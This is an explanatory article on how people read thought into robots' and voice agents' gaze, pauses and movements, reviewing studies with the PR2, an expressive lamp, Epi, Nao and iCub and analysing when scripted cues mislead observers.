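# Facial expressions, gaze and pauses in robots and voice agents as misleading signs of thought

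## How people read thought from faces, gaze and pauses

People often show what they are thinking without saying it. They look away while working something out, frown, say "um" or pause before answering. Many robots, animated characters and voice assistants now produce the same signals, often because designers wanted them to be easier to talk to. Psychologists, linguists and roboticists study how observers interpret these expressive cues, meaning any facial movement, gaze shift, pause, sound or gesture that an observer can read as a sign of an inner state. A machine can produce a cue without having the inner state, and observers may then credit it with more reasoning, sincerity or intent than it has. This error is called over-attribution.

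Imagine a robot at a hospital reception desk. A visitor asks how to get a wheelchair to a ward on the fourth floor while the main lift is out of order. The robot tilts its head up and to one side, plays a low "hmm", and two seconds later gives a route. The software had finished computing the route before the head began to move. A rule triggers the tilt and the "hmm" after every question of more than ten words.

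The robot did not deliberate during the two-second pause, though the visitor may well leave believing that it was weighing the options. For a person, deliberation is weighing alternatives before answering or acting; for a machine, it is extra computation that can change the output, and nothing that ran during the pause could have changed this output. The head tilt was a scripted cue, which appears on a schedule or by a designer's rule, regardless of what the system is computing. If the software had tilted the head only while the route search was still running, the tilt would have been a state-linked cue, which is triggered by a measured variable inside the system.

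The visitor's reading is not a silly one. It would have been a fair guess about a human receptionist.

### What the cues mean between people

Gaze aversion, or looking away from a conversation partner, can be a sign of thought. In *Gaze aversion as a cognitive load management strategy in autism spectrum disorder* (Doherty-Sneddon, Riby and Whittle, 2011), an experimenter asked schoolchildren mental arithmetic questions face to face, looking at the child throughout, and the researchers timed from video how long each child looked away. Twenty typically developing children looked away for 70% of the time they spent thinking about easy sums, 88% for moderate sums and 92% for hard ones, but only 19 to 28% of the time they spent listening to the questions. They therefore looked away for a share of the time about three and a half times as large when thinking as when listening. This makes looking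 away good evidence that a child is thinking, but much weaker evidence of how hard, since the share rose by less than a third from easy sums to hard ones.

The usual explanation is that a face carries a lot of information, so looking away frees capacity for the sum. Doherty-Sneddon and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained children to look away more, and the children did better on their tasks. On a rival account, the eye movements are a by-product of searching memory and have no function of their own. On both accounts, people look away more when they are thinking harder. This also happens outside the classroom. In the three mobile eye-tracking experiments of *The role of cognitive load in modulating social looking*, people looked less at another person when they carried a heavier mental load. The strength of the link varies between groups. Autistic children in the arithmetic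 study looked away for 37% of listening time and 74% of thinking time, so a glimpse of one of them looking away would favour thinking over listening by a factor of only two.

Pauses are harder to read, because ordinary conversation leaves little room for them. Levinson and Torreira (2015) point out in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* that the typical gap between one speaker's turn and the next is about 200 milliseconds, while planning even a single word takes 600 milliseconds or more. People must therefore start preparing an answer before the question ends. This means that response latency, the time between the end of a user's turn and the start of the answer, does not measure how long the answerer spent thinking, even in humans.

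What counts as slow also depends on who is talking. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives figures from a comparison of ten languages, which found a mean gap of 208 milliseconds, with Japanese speakers at 7 and Danish speakers at 469. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later analysis of 24 languages with an average of only 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, leave about three quarters of a second between question and answer, and that about half of the silences in their recorded conversations last longer than 0.9 seconds. The relationship between the speakers also matters, as *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* found.

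In English and Dutch, at least, a long gap after a request or an invitation usually precedes an unwelcome response, such as a refusal. Levinson and Torreira reprint a phone call in which a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and supplies the answer himself: "Probably not." *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015) cites a corpus of English conversation in which 37% of responses to requests, offers and the like were unwelcome. Among responses that came after 700 milliseconds or more, about two thirds were.

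To test whether people use this regularity while listening, Bögels and colleagues took 120 recorded Dutch requests, offers, proposals and invitations and spliced a bare "yes" or "no" onto each after a gap of 300 or 1,000 milliseconds. They then measured the N400, a brain response that is smaller when a word fits its context, in 32 listeners. "No" produced a larger N400 than "yes" after the short gap, but the difference disappeared after the long one. Only one participant later reported having noticed anything about the timing.

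Faces shift expectations in a similar way. Emmendorfer and Holler (2025), in *Facial signals shape predictions about the nature of upcoming conversational responses*, showed 77 Dutch speakers an animated woman listening to a question and asked them to rate her coming answer from 1 (definitely yes) to 6 (definitely no). A straight gaze scored 3.08, a downward glance 3.91 and a frown 4.34. A squint scored 3.50 and split the ratings almost evenly, perhaps because viewers took it for thinking. So looking away, which went with effort in the arithmetic sessions, made viewers lean towards expecting a refusal when the question was an invitation, even though the animated woman had no answer in mind.

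People who hesitate before answering a factual question tend to be less sure of the answer. Krahmer and Swerts (2005), in *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*, filmed 20 adults answering 40 quiz questions. They then asked the speakers how sure they were that they would recognise each correct answer in a multiple-choice test, and put the replies on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers with an "uh" or "um" averaged 0.81, against 0.93 for answers without one. Answers after a delay averaged 0.75, against 0.93 for answers without a delay. The pattern reversed when speakers said "I don't know", which averaged 0.60 after a delay and 0.31 without one, presumably because the slower speakers had found something in memory worth searching for.

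Other adults who watched the clips rated confident speakers at 0.79 and unsure ones at 0.32. They mostly read the cues correctly, though the task was easier because the clips came from the extremes of each speaker's range. Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues (2003), in *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty*, had already found that looking up, down or to the side goes with lower confidence in an answer. They wanted animated agents to use such signals to show the system's level of confidence in what it has found.

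Listeners also hear a pause as a sign of lying. People do answer more slowly on average when they lie, but *Slow Lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2020) shows that observers readily apply this average to single cases. It reports 14 experiments with 7,565 participants. In one, adding two seconds of silence to recordings of otherwise identical answers was enough to lower their rated sincerity. In another, participants watched actors playing suspects deny a theft. They judged the suspect guilty 40% of the time when the denial came at once and 73% of the time when it came after about five seconds. An audio editor or an actor had produced these pauses, with no lie behind them. The effect was weaker when participants could attribute the delay to mental effort, for instance because the question concerned the distant past.

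Human cues are also an imperfect guide to thought. The thinking face is the expression people show while working out an answer, such as lowered brows and narrowed eyes, often with a gaze into the middle distance. Darwin took the vacant look of someone lost in thought as a sign of an actual state of mind. Later, Goodwin and Goodwin studied people searching for a word and interpreted the thinking face as a public signal that the speaker is still engaged and has not given up the turn. Heller (2021), in *Embodied Displays of "Doing Thinking"*, agrees with Goodwin and Goodwin. Her recordings of groups of 10- to 13-year-olds reaching joint decisions contain 57 such displays, 28 of them from children who were not speaking at the time.

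The two views can be combined, since a person can show an audience that they are thinking while actually thinking. The arithmetic study gives good reason to believe that people often do both. The public-signal view also allows a robot's "hmm" a legitimate use, which is to hold the robot's turn in the conversation while its next sentence loads.

### What changes when the speaker is a machine

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to things that are not human. Hoorn and Tuinhof (2019), in *A Robot's Sense-making of Fallacies and Rhetorical Tropes*, describe one form of it as a logical error: whatever is in pain says "ouch"; the robot says "ouch"; therefore the robot is in pain. The conclusion does not follow, because a loudspeaker can play "ouch" for many reasons. People can make the same mistake when they hear the receptionist robot's "hmm" and conclude that it is thinking. Deng,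 Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, warn that an engaging robot body can raise unrealistic expectations and leave people feeling deceived.

A related line of research, called "computers are social actors", holds that people apply social rules to computers even though they know, and say when asked, that a computer is a machine. Politeness is the standard example. Social behaviour towards a robot is therefore poor evidence of a mistaken belief about it.

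The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for the more general habit of explaining a thing's behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions instead of by its mechanism. Someone playing chess against a program does well to think "it wants to get its queen out early", because the prediction works and tracing the code would take far too long. The player can do this without deciding what, if anything, goes on inside the program. Likewise, somebody who says a robot is thinking may believe that it is, or may just be using the handiest words.

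Three questions about any expressive cue therefore need separate answers:

1. Does the observer infer a state from it?
2. Does the cue track that state?
3. Does the inference change what the observer believes or does?

In the hospital example, the visitor's impression shows whether they inferred anything from the robot's head tilt. The robot's code and logs show whether the tilt tracked anything, which no experiment on visitors can establish. The visitor's next actions, such as following the route without looking at the signs, show whether the inference mattered. Krahmer and Swerts could study both inference and tracking because they could compare each speaker's own report of confidence with the judges' ratings. An experimenter who scripts a robot's movements knows in advance that the cue tracks nothing, and learns only about the observer.

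Rating scales with items such as "it seemed to be thinking" are a convenient way to measure whether people infer thought. But a high score may reflect only how convincing the performance was. People leaving a theatre will agree that Hamlet seemed to hesitate without believing that the actor was unsure of the next line. Similarly, a participant who gives a robot with a furrowed brow 6 out of 7 may be accurately reporting that the brow was a good imitation.

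To test whether participants hold a belief, an experimenter has to ask something they would answer differently if they held it, such as whether the robot would have given a worse answer if hurried, or how much money they will stake on the route. The guilty verdicts that Ziano and Wang collected are somewhat stronger evidence of belief than ratings of sincerity, but a verdict in an online study has no consequences for the participant. Playing along and believing may also not be fully separate. Hoorn and Tuinhof cite research in which people who became absorbed in a story shifted their real beliefs towards it, and they expect the same of people who play along with a robot companion.

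### When a cue misleads

A little probability makes the idea of a misleading cue exact. The likelihood ratio of a cue is how much more often the cue appears when a state is present than when it is absent:

likelihood ratio = P(cue | state present) / P(cue | state absent)

An observer who sees the cue should multiply the prior odds of the state by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the cue carries no information and the estimate should not change.

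Suppose a person thinks at length about 30% of their answers, and pauses before 60% of these considered answers and 15% of the quick ones. A pause is then four times as likely before a considered answer as before a quick one (a likelihood ratio of 4). Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are considered and 700 are quick, and pauses come before 180 of the considered answers and 105 of the quick ones. Since 180 of the 285 answers with a pause are considered, a listener who hears a pause is right to raise the estimated chance that the answer is considered from 30% to about 63%.

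Suppose the same listener hears a robot that also gives extended processing to 30% of its answers, but pauses equally often before answers with and without it. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the correct estimate stays at 30%, whether the robot pauses before a tenth of its answers or all of them. A listener who applies the human ratio will still estimate 63%, which is 33 percentage points too high. The more the ratio observers assume differs from the machine's actual ratio, the more the cue misleads them. A scripted pause therefore need not mislead a listener who knows it is scripted and discounts it.

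The likelihood ratio of 4 is invented for the example, but real ones can be close to it. In the English corpus that Bögels and colleagues cite, a gap of 700 milliseconds or more raises the odds of an unwelcome response from 37:63 to about 2:1, which implies a ratio of roughly 3.4.

If a pause is informative, so is its absence. Of the 715 answers that the person in the example gives without pausing, only 120 (17%) are considered. If a robot considers 30% of its answers but never pauses, however much it computes, the same listener would estimate that share at 17%. Removing a robot's scripted pauses would therefore make that listener underestimate the share of considered answers instead of overestimating it.

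## A robot animated to think before it acts

A robot that stays still while it computes a movement looks idle. When it finishes computing, it may start moving suddenly, which can startle people nearby or endanger those standing too close. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), in *Expressing Thought*, report that even robotics researchers sometimes mistake a planning robot for an idle one, and that some have had near misses with moving robot arms.

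Their proposed remedy came from film. Dooley was a character animator at Pixar, and the other two worked at Willow Garage, the company behind the PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms. Animators use anticipation, which prepares the audience for an action, for instance by having a character reach back before throwing. A companion principle, follow-through, brings the action to a believable end. Animated characters don't decide anything, but John Lasseter of Pixar, who applied these principles from Disney's hand-drawn films to computer animation, advised moving their eyes or head first so that their actions seem thought through. If a character is about to snatch cheese from a mousetrap, the eyes should go to the cheese well before the hand does, because the decision is a big one.

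Dooley animated a computer model of the PR2 doing four tasks: opening a door, delivering a drink, ushering a person into a room, and asking someone to help plug it into a power outlet. In the version without forethought, the robot made only the movements the task needed, much as the real PR2 did at the time. In the version with forethought, it made extra movements an instant before the task itself. It looked in the direction it was about to turn, rolled very slightly forward or back to show engagement, and raised or lowered its torso a little to show confidence or doubt. At the door, it also looked around the handle and scratched its head.

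The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 2 design. Each of the 273 online respondents saw the robot show forethought in every clip or in none, and react to the outcome in every clip or in none. Everyone saw it succeed at two tasks and fail at the other two. When it reacted, the robot rolled away at a lively pace after a success and slumped off slowly after a failure.

Respondents watched four clips of the robot preparing to act and then four of the outcomes. After each clip they wrote down what they thought the robot was trying to do, and rated the robot on seven scales that included appeal, intelligence, competence and safety. The researchers measured readability by checking the written answers for keywords and by asking respondents how sure they were of their answers, from 1 to 7. An answer about the door counted as correct if it contained "open" or "enter".

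### Surer, but no more accurate

Forethought made no significant difference to whether viewers named the robot's aim (F(1,1083) = 0.82, p = .37). But viewers who saw forethought were surer of their answers (5.69 against 5.20) and found the robot more appealing (4.83 against 4.27) and more approachable (5.05 against 4.54). Their ratings of its intelligence and competence did not change significantly.

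The sureness result looks solid. The analysis has almost as many degrees of freedom as there were answers, even though each person gave four, and this can overstate the evidence for a difference. But the difference would still be significant at the 5% level even if each person's four answers had been identical.

Forethought may have made people overconfident, but keywords are a blunt measure of accuracy. The share of correct answers ranged from 84% for the door to 29% for ushering, where only "direct" and "greet" counted. Somebody who wrote that the robot was showing a guest where to go would have been marked wrong. The scenes may also have given the answer away, as the researchers point out, since a clip containing only a robot, a person and a door leaves little to guess. They do not give separate accuracy figures for clips with and without forethought, so forethought could still have improved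 accuracy slightly.

The accuracy question also had little to do with the original hazard. A person standing beside a PR2 needs to know whether and when it will move more than what it is trying to achieve. Forethought may have made the coming movement obvious, which would have given viewers some reason to feel surer. Takayama and colleagues also asked respondents what they would do next in the place of the person in the clip, which might have revealed whether they would step back. The paper reports no results for that question, so the experiment leaves the safety argument untested.

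They suggest that the software that schedules a robot's tasks could trigger a display of forethought just before each action. The display would then be a state-linked cue, but the state would be imminent movement. The planning would already be over, as it was for the receptionist robot. The PR2 would still look idle while it planned, unless the display also ran then, as it does in some later systems.

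Reacting to the outcome made the robot seem smarter. The researchers averaged intelligence and competence into a single "smart" score, which rose from 3.86 without a reaction to 4.72 with one. Looking pleased or disappointed raised the score about as much as succeeding at the task did, which raised it from 3.86 to 4.74. The averages for reactions pool successes and failures, but the researchers conclude that a robot can reduce the bad impression left by a failure by visibly acknowledging it.

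Viewers had a decent reason to rate the robot higher when it reacted to failure, because a robot that slumps after failing to open a door appears to have detected the failure, which is a useful ability. In the clips, however, the animator knew the outcome and drew the slump to match. A real robot would deserve the higher rating only if its own failure detection triggered the reaction.

Later designers have sometimes cited the PR2 experiment without mentioning that viewers got no better at naming the robot's aim. *How to Make People Think You're Thinking if You're a Drawing Robot*, by Dell'Ariccia, Bremers and colleagues, describes a pen plotter that plays tic-tac-toe and wanders slowly around the grid before drawing its mark. The paper cites the PR2 work for the claim that forethought improves readability, but omits the null result. The team had not yet tested the plotter's movements on players.

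The wider evidence on animated anticipation is thin. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (Schulz, Torresen and Herstad, 2019) reviewed 27 studies and found only two that used it, one of which was the PR2 experiment. The other involved Shimon, a robot that improvises on the marimba with human musicians, who can see a mallet heading for the next note and play in time with it. Shimon has to move the mallet to strike the note, so the cue is hard to separate from the action, whereas a PR2 can scratch its head whether or not it then opens the door.

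### An expressive lamp

More recently, *ELEGNT* (Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues, 2025) examined how expressive movement affects impressions of Apple's robotic lamp, which has a lamp head on a six-jointed arm. The team filmed the lamp doing six tasks, each in two versions. One version moved only as the task required, while the other added expressive movements such as leaning in with apparent curiosity. When a person asked the expressive lamp to reach a spot that was too far away, it hesitated, stretched, looked back and shook its head before a spoken reply. The plain version moved to its limit and announced the error.

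The 21 people whose ratings counted, all recruited inside the organisation, gave the expressive version an average of 56.16 out of 100 and the plain one 28.77. The gap is large, but the study's design made a large gap more likely, because every viewer saw both versions and, in the music task, one lamp danced while the other stood still. The difference was largest for perceived character and smallest for perceived intelligence. In the three practical tasks (lighting a photograph, projecting instructions and reporting the failed reach), expressive movement made no significant difference to perceived intelligence, engagement or willingness to interact.

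Some viewers objected to the acting. One disliked the lamp's attempt to gain momentum in the failed reach "as it seems fake". Another thought that the lamp had no camera in its head and was only pretending to look at some notes. The head does contain a camera, but the viewer was right that the look was a pretence, because the team had recorded the movements in advance and camera input could not have changed them. Viewers also read inner states into the plain lamp, which had no added expressive movement. One wrote that it "seemed to struggle" as it reached its limit.

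The study measured only ratings and comments, so it cannot show whether people would work better with an expressive lamp. Several viewers of the photography task expected people to work worse with it, and found it less predictable or less steady.

### Robot arms that hesitate

When two people reach for the same object, hesitating lets them settle who goes first without speaking. In *What should a robot do?*, Moon (2012) recorded people hesitating as they reached, extracted the characteristic pattern of acceleration and programmed it into a robot arm. People recognised the arm's movement as hesitation, both in online surveys and while sharing a task with the robot. But compared with the abrupt stop typical of an industrial robot, the hesitation did not significantly improve or worsen the human-robot team's performance or people's view of the robot.

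A second design did better. *Negotiating with robots* (Moon, 2017) describes software that generates hesitations in real time as the person moves, so that the person and the robot can work out who yields. Conflicts ended sooner and the outcome of the shared task was significantly better, with no loss of safety. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (Moon, Hashmi and colleagues, 2021) also reports positive results compared with a robot that stopped without negotiating.

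The results probably differed because the second robot's hesitation was part of an exchange. The person could press on or hold back, and the robot's next movement depended on that choice. The earlier hesitation looked human but served the same purpose as an ordinary emergency stop. Neither result requires anyone to believe that the arm was thinking. A person sharing a table with a robot can respond when it slows down to yield without guessing at its thoughts, just as a driver can respond to another car slowing at a junction without guessing at the other driver's.

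A robot's gaze can also affect when people act. *On-The-Go Robot-to-Human Handovers with a Mobile Manipulator* (2022) cites a finding that people reach for an offered object earlier if the robot keeps looking at their face. In Moon's 2017 experiments, a robot's gaze likewise affected when people reached.

It is easier to recognise a state in a robot's movement than to coordinate with it. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) designed arm movements to express confidence, curiosity, hesitance and fear, using elements such as pauses, retreats and small twitches. In a video study, viewers chose the intended state more often than any other for every movement. The researchers want robots to signal real uncertainty about what they perceive, and they note that a robot that always moves in the same way may look more certain than it should. The study did not test whether people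 use these signals well, or whether the signals would be accurate when a working robot produced them.

People can also interpret a pause in a movement in ways unrelated to thought. Bector and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Zhou and others in which changing the timing of a robot arm's movements altered how confident the arm seemed, and even what people assumed about the object it was handling. If a robot slows down while lifting a cup, people may think that the robot is unsure or that the cup is heavy.

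### Epi's hovering hand

Researchers at Lund University tested whether people would interpret a robot's pause as thinking. Their humanoid robot Epi played eight games of tic-tac-toe against each of 17 people, placing coloured balls on a grid. Participants believed the robot was autonomous, but a researcher behind a curtain chose each move and triggered a pre-recorded movement, a setup known as a Wizard of Oz study. The robot never paused with six of the players. With another six, its hand sometimes hovered over the grid for 4 seconds before releasing the ball, and with the remaining five, the pauses lasted 10 seconds.

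The pilot report, *Is there Really an Effect of Time Delays on Perceived Fluency* (Stedtler, Fantasia and colleagues, 2024), found no significant differences between the groups in ratings of fluency, trust, likability or human-likeness. *Gaze and movement adaptation in response to delayed robotic movement during turn-taking* (Stedtler, Fantasia and colleagues, 2025) then looked for effects that questionnaires might miss. The researchers expected players to take the 4-second delay for a thinking pause and to become more engaged, which would show in where they looked.

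Contrary to the prediction, players who experienced no delays looked at Epi's hand for 40.6% of the time, compared with 28.8% in the 4-second group and 31.1% in the 10-second group. While the hand hovered, players looked at the robot's face for 19% to 30% of the time, depending on the game, compared with 2% to 6% outside the delays. The face showed them nothing useful. People might look at a robot's face during a delay because they expect to find signs of thought there, or because they want to know whether the robot has crashed. Gaze alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but players who looked at the face for longer also rated the interaction as less fluent, which fits the second explanation better.

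The delays may also have slowed the players down. Players' turns lasted 6.1 seconds on average in the 4-second group and 4.6 seconds in the group without delays. The 10-second group averaged 5.3 seconds, which did not differ significantly from either, so longer delays did not consistently go with slower play. With so few players, the experiment could easily have missed real effects. The researchers estimated that the chance of detecting differences in gaze frequency of the size they observed was 53% at best, and often far lower.

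Unplanned failures gave players better evidence about what the pauses meant. *Helping or watching it happen* (Stedtler, Harrison and Fantasia, 2026), which analysed video of the games, notes that Epi sometimes dropped its ball in the middle of a delay. Its hand kept hovering and then completed the movement. Until then the pause could have looked like thinking, but a player paying attention would have noticed the missing ball.

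Epi still seemed to act with purpose after some of its failures. In one game it failed to pick up its ball, moved its empty hand to a square, opened it and withdrew. The woman playing against it waited briefly and then placed her own ball in the square farthest from her, blocking the line Epi would have completed if the move had worked. She treated the failed move as a real turn with a plan behind it, although the plan was that of the researcher behind the curtain.

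## Gaze aversion and eye contact in the Nao and iCub robots

Epi's players often looked at its face during a delay, although the face showed them nothing. Other researchers have made a robot look away during the silence, as people do when they are working out an answer. A listener might then believe the robot is thinking. The listener might also wait longer before speaking again, which can happen even without that belief.

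A group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested for both, first with animated characters on a screen and then with Nao, a white plastic humanoid about two feet tall.

### When to look away

For *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Virtual Agents* (2013), Andrist, Mutlu and Gleicher first filmed 24 pairs of strangers talking. One person in each pair had to find out the other's taste in films and recommend one. Coders marked each glance away from the partner and decided whether it went with thinking, helped the speaker take or keep the turn, or simply made the conversation less intense.

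When speakers appeared to be thinking or remembering, usually at the start of an answer, they looked away for an average of 3.5 seconds, from 1.3 seconds before the moment the coders had marked to 2.2 seconds after it. They looked up in 39% of these cases, compared with 14% when they looked away to ease intimacy. To claim the turn, speakers looked away at the start of 73% of utterances, and they looked back about 2.4 seconds before they finished. Listeners looked away for about a second at a time, with roughly seven seconds in between.

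The researchers built these figures into software that controls a character's gaze. It draws the start and end of each glance from normal distributions with the measured means and spreads. It schedules the thinking glances first, then the turn-taking glances, and fits the intimacy glances into the remaining time.

The coders could not observe anyone's thoughts, so they marked when a person looked as if they were thinking, probably judging partly by the person's gaze. The model therefore describes how thinking looks from outside, which is what an animator needs, but it is weaker evidence of when people actually think.

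In the characters, the thinking glance was a scripted cue. The researchers labelled some of the prepared answers "cognitively difficult", and the software placed a glance at the start of each one. The software can time a glance to begin 1.3 seconds before an answer only if the answer is already planned. Andrist and colleagues note that a separate program modelling cognition could set the thinking moments instead. The glance would become a state-linked cue if that program were really working something out at those moments.

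### Longer waits, mixed ratings

Twenty-four people talked to four life-size characters projected on a screen. For eight of them, the characters looked away at the times the model set. For another eight, the characters never looked away. For the remaining eight, the model's timing was reversed, so the characters made eye contact when they should have looked away, and vice versa.

Reversing the timing keeps the number of glances the same but changes how long they last. A listening character that should look away for about one second in eight would instead look away for about seven. The badly timed characters may therefore have done worse because they hardly looked at people, rather than because of the timing itself.

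Each character had its own task. Norman, a trainee at a library help desk, stayed silent for 4 to 10 seconds before answering each of five questions, and the researchers timed how long people waited before asking again. Jasmin answered job interview questions, and people rated her answers. Lily, a trainee therapist's aide, asked increasingly personal questions, and the researchers counted the words in the replies. Ivy paused for 2 to 4 seconds in the middle of her answers, and the researchers timed how long people waited before speaking.

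The paper's test statistics imply roughly the following advantages for well-timed glances, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Compared with no glances | Compared with badly timed glances |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before repeating a question to Norman | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rated thoughtfulness of Jasmin's answers | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Words of personal disclosure to Lily | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait during Ivy's pause | 0.7 | 0.4 (not significant) |

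People waited longer for a character that looked away, but did not find its answers any more thoughtful. Andrist and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the character's glances during a conversation but not attribute thought to it when asked to reflect afterwards.

A simpler explanation is that Jasmin's answers came from real job interviews and did not depend on where she looked, so people who rated the answers on their merits had no reason to rate them differently. Nobody asked the participants whether a character was thinking. The paper bases its claim that characters with well-timed glances "are perceived as thinking" on the longer waits for Norman.

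The researchers had told participants to repeat a question if they thought Norman had not understood it or was not going to answer, so a longer wait shows that they still expected an answer. They might have expected one because Norman seemed to be thinking, but a progress bar could have had the same effect. Norman was always going to answer, so the glance gave them a true belief about what he would do next, even if some of them also formed a false one about what he was doing in the meantime.

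As with the PR2 experiment, the statistics should be treated with caution because each task's 120 responses came from only 24 people. None of the differences would remain significant if each person had responded identically every time, whereas the PR2 result on sureness would. Responses from the same person are rarely that similar, so the effects may well be real, but the evidence for them is weaker than the p-values suggest.

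Nao's eyes do not move, so Andrist, Tan and colleagues (2014), in *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Humanlike Robots*, made it look away by turning its whole head. The head also followed the person's face to keep eye contact and made small random movements so that the robot would seem lifelike. The software had to combine all three kinds of movement, and people had to be able to tell an intentional gaze aversion from a random movement. The 30 participants were students, according to The Dish's *Trusting A Shifty Eye* (2014), and the robots played roles such as librarian.

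Participants thought the robot looked away on purpose, found it more thoughtful and interrupted it less. Mutlu said in Science Update's *Robot Gaze Aversion* (2018) that the robot did worse on all three counts when it never looked away or did so at the wrong times. But the robot did not get people to reveal more about themselves. One question that failed to draw longer answers was "What is something you don't like about yourself?", according to Popular Science's *Robots Seem More Thoughtful If They Glance Away While They Talk*.

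Only the effect on interruptions appeared in both studies. The characters' glances increased disclosure but not rated thoughtfulness, while Nao's increased rated thoughtfulness but not disclosure. A physical robot turning its head may be more noticeable than a projected face moving its eyes, which could explain Nao's higher ratings. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since both studies were small and the disclosure results for the characters had p-values of .037 and .042.

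The word "intentional" is also ambiguous. Participants may have meant that the robot had a reason for looking away, or only that the movement was not a malfunction. They would be right in the second sense, because the researchers had programmed the movement on purpose.

A person's gaze is a less direct measure of whether they see a mind in the robot. Children often look away from an adult while doing sums. *The Mind in the Machine* examined whether they do the same with a humanoid robot, and reported that mind perception affected how much they looked away. This measure does not depend on the child's choice of words. But a child could look away simply because a face is distracting, without holding any belief about the robot, so the measure cannot settle what the child believes.

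### Asking people what iCub was doing

iCub is a child-sized humanoid built at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa. It has 53 degrees of freedom, and unlike Nao it has moving camera eyes, so it can make or break eye contact without turning its head. Much of the work with it is psychology rather than product design. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* proposes robots as stand-ins for human partners, which would free experiments on social thinking from pictures on a screen. But it notes that researchers first have to find out whether, and when, people attribute mental states to robots at all.

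Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, developed a questionnaire called InStance. It has 34 short picture stories, each with three photographs of iCub grasping, pointing, looking or moving its head. Each story has two sentences below it, with a slider between them. One sentence explains the behaviour in mental terms such as desire or curiosity, and the other in mechanical terms such as calibration or a malfunction. For example, when iCub picks out a tool, people choose between "grasped the closest object" and "was fascinated by tool use". The slider starts in the middle, and people move it towards the explanation they find more plausible.

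The mechanical sentences represent what Dennett called the design stance, predicting a thing's behaviour from how it is built to work, as a driver does when pressing the brake. The researchers kept iCub's facial expression the same in all the stories so that a smile in one story could not push answers towards the mental descriptions.

It was difficult to write sentences that didn't hint at a mind. Fourteen volunteers with philosophy degrees, who didn't know the sentences described a robot, rated the first drafts from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the ones meant to be mechanistic averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. The researchers then revised 15 of the 35 sentence pairs they had at that stage.

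The 106 Italian speakers who completed the questionnaire leaned towards mechanical explanations but also gave many mental ones. This result is a baseline for one robot that later experimenters can try to raise or lower. Marchesi and colleagues did not compare iCub with a person or a less humanlike machine. They also note that people may treat a robot as if it had mental states without believing that it has any.

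The slider cannot separate those two attitudes, because "was fascinated by tool use" may just be the better caption. The questionnaire also records what people conclude when they look at photographs at leisure, and they may respond differently to a robot in the room. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* makes this criticism of earlier surveys, in which people judged robots' behaviour about as intentional as the same behaviour by humans. Those surveys used written scenarios or pictures, so they measured how people think about a behaviour rather than how they react to it.

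People also differ in how readily they choose mental explanations. In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) ran two further studies to validate the test as a measure of these differences, and found that it had a reliable structure. This makes the test better for comparing people or conditions, but a high score still does not show what a person believes.

### Friendly, humanlike and repetitive behaviour

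The Genoa group then tried to raise the scores. In three experiments, 119 people judged pictures of iCub before and after spending time with it. In two of the experiments, iCub greeted them, asked their names, kept eye contact and watched short videos with them, reacting with sounds and expressions of sadness, awe or happiness. In the third, it made no eye contact, spoke only about its calibration and responded to the videos with beeps and repetitive movements. People became more likely to describe iCub's actions as intentional after it behaved sociably, but not after it behaved mechanically.

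Speech, facial expression and eye contact changed together, so the experiments do not show how much eye contact contributed. The researchers also controlled part of the sociable behaviour remotely and could make it fit the occasion better than a fixed program would.

Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* reported that the robot had tricked people into thinking it was self-aware, but the test included no questions about self-awareness. People who move a slider towards "was fascinated" after half an hour with a chatty robot may have picked up a way of talking about it. They may also have come to believe that it has feelings, but a better test of that would have been to ask them whether it would be wrong to switch iCub off in the middle of a video.

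Other experiments changed only how iCub moved. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, people watched it pretend to play solitaire on a laptop while videos ran on a second monitor to its left. In one condition, its eye and head movements reproduced those of a person the researchers had recorded in an earlier experiment on distraction. These movements had followed the person's attention, but iCub was only replaying them. In the other condition, it repeated a single pattern. Afterwards, the participants took the InStance test while the researchers measured their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort. Pupil size predicted whether a participant favoured mental or mechanical explanations, which suggests that people interpret the same behaviour differently.

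*Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting* added a behavioural measure. iCub looked towards one of two screens, and people responded to a target that appeared on one of them. People generally respond faster when a face has just looked towards the target, an effect called gaze cueing. The robot's repetitive behaviour affected both how intentional it seemed and how people's attention followed its gaze. A shift of attention is harder to fake than a rating, although people can also follow a pointing arrow without thinking it has intentions.

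### A Turing test without words

Timing alone can make people suspect that a person is controlling a robot. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes tests in which a robot pointed or looked at a stimulus on a screen after a delay. The delay was either fixed or set by a person's key presses, and participants could tell the two apart. People rarely respond after exactly the same interval twice, so a constant delay is a good clue that a program is controlling the robot.

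In 2022, Ciardo and colleagues tested whether a program could pass for a human if its response times varied. Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* describes the task as a shape and colour matching game. Participants came in pairs, and each played alongside an iCub. Sometimes the other member of the pair controlled the robot's button presses from another room. At other times, a program controlled them, with response times that varied within the human range. The participant had to judge which was in control.

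People recognised human control more often than chance, but they could not reliably recognise the program. The program's response times had a human range but not a human distribution. Human response times usually cluster at the fast end and tail off towards the slow end, and participants apparently did not need to see that pattern to suspect that a person was in control.

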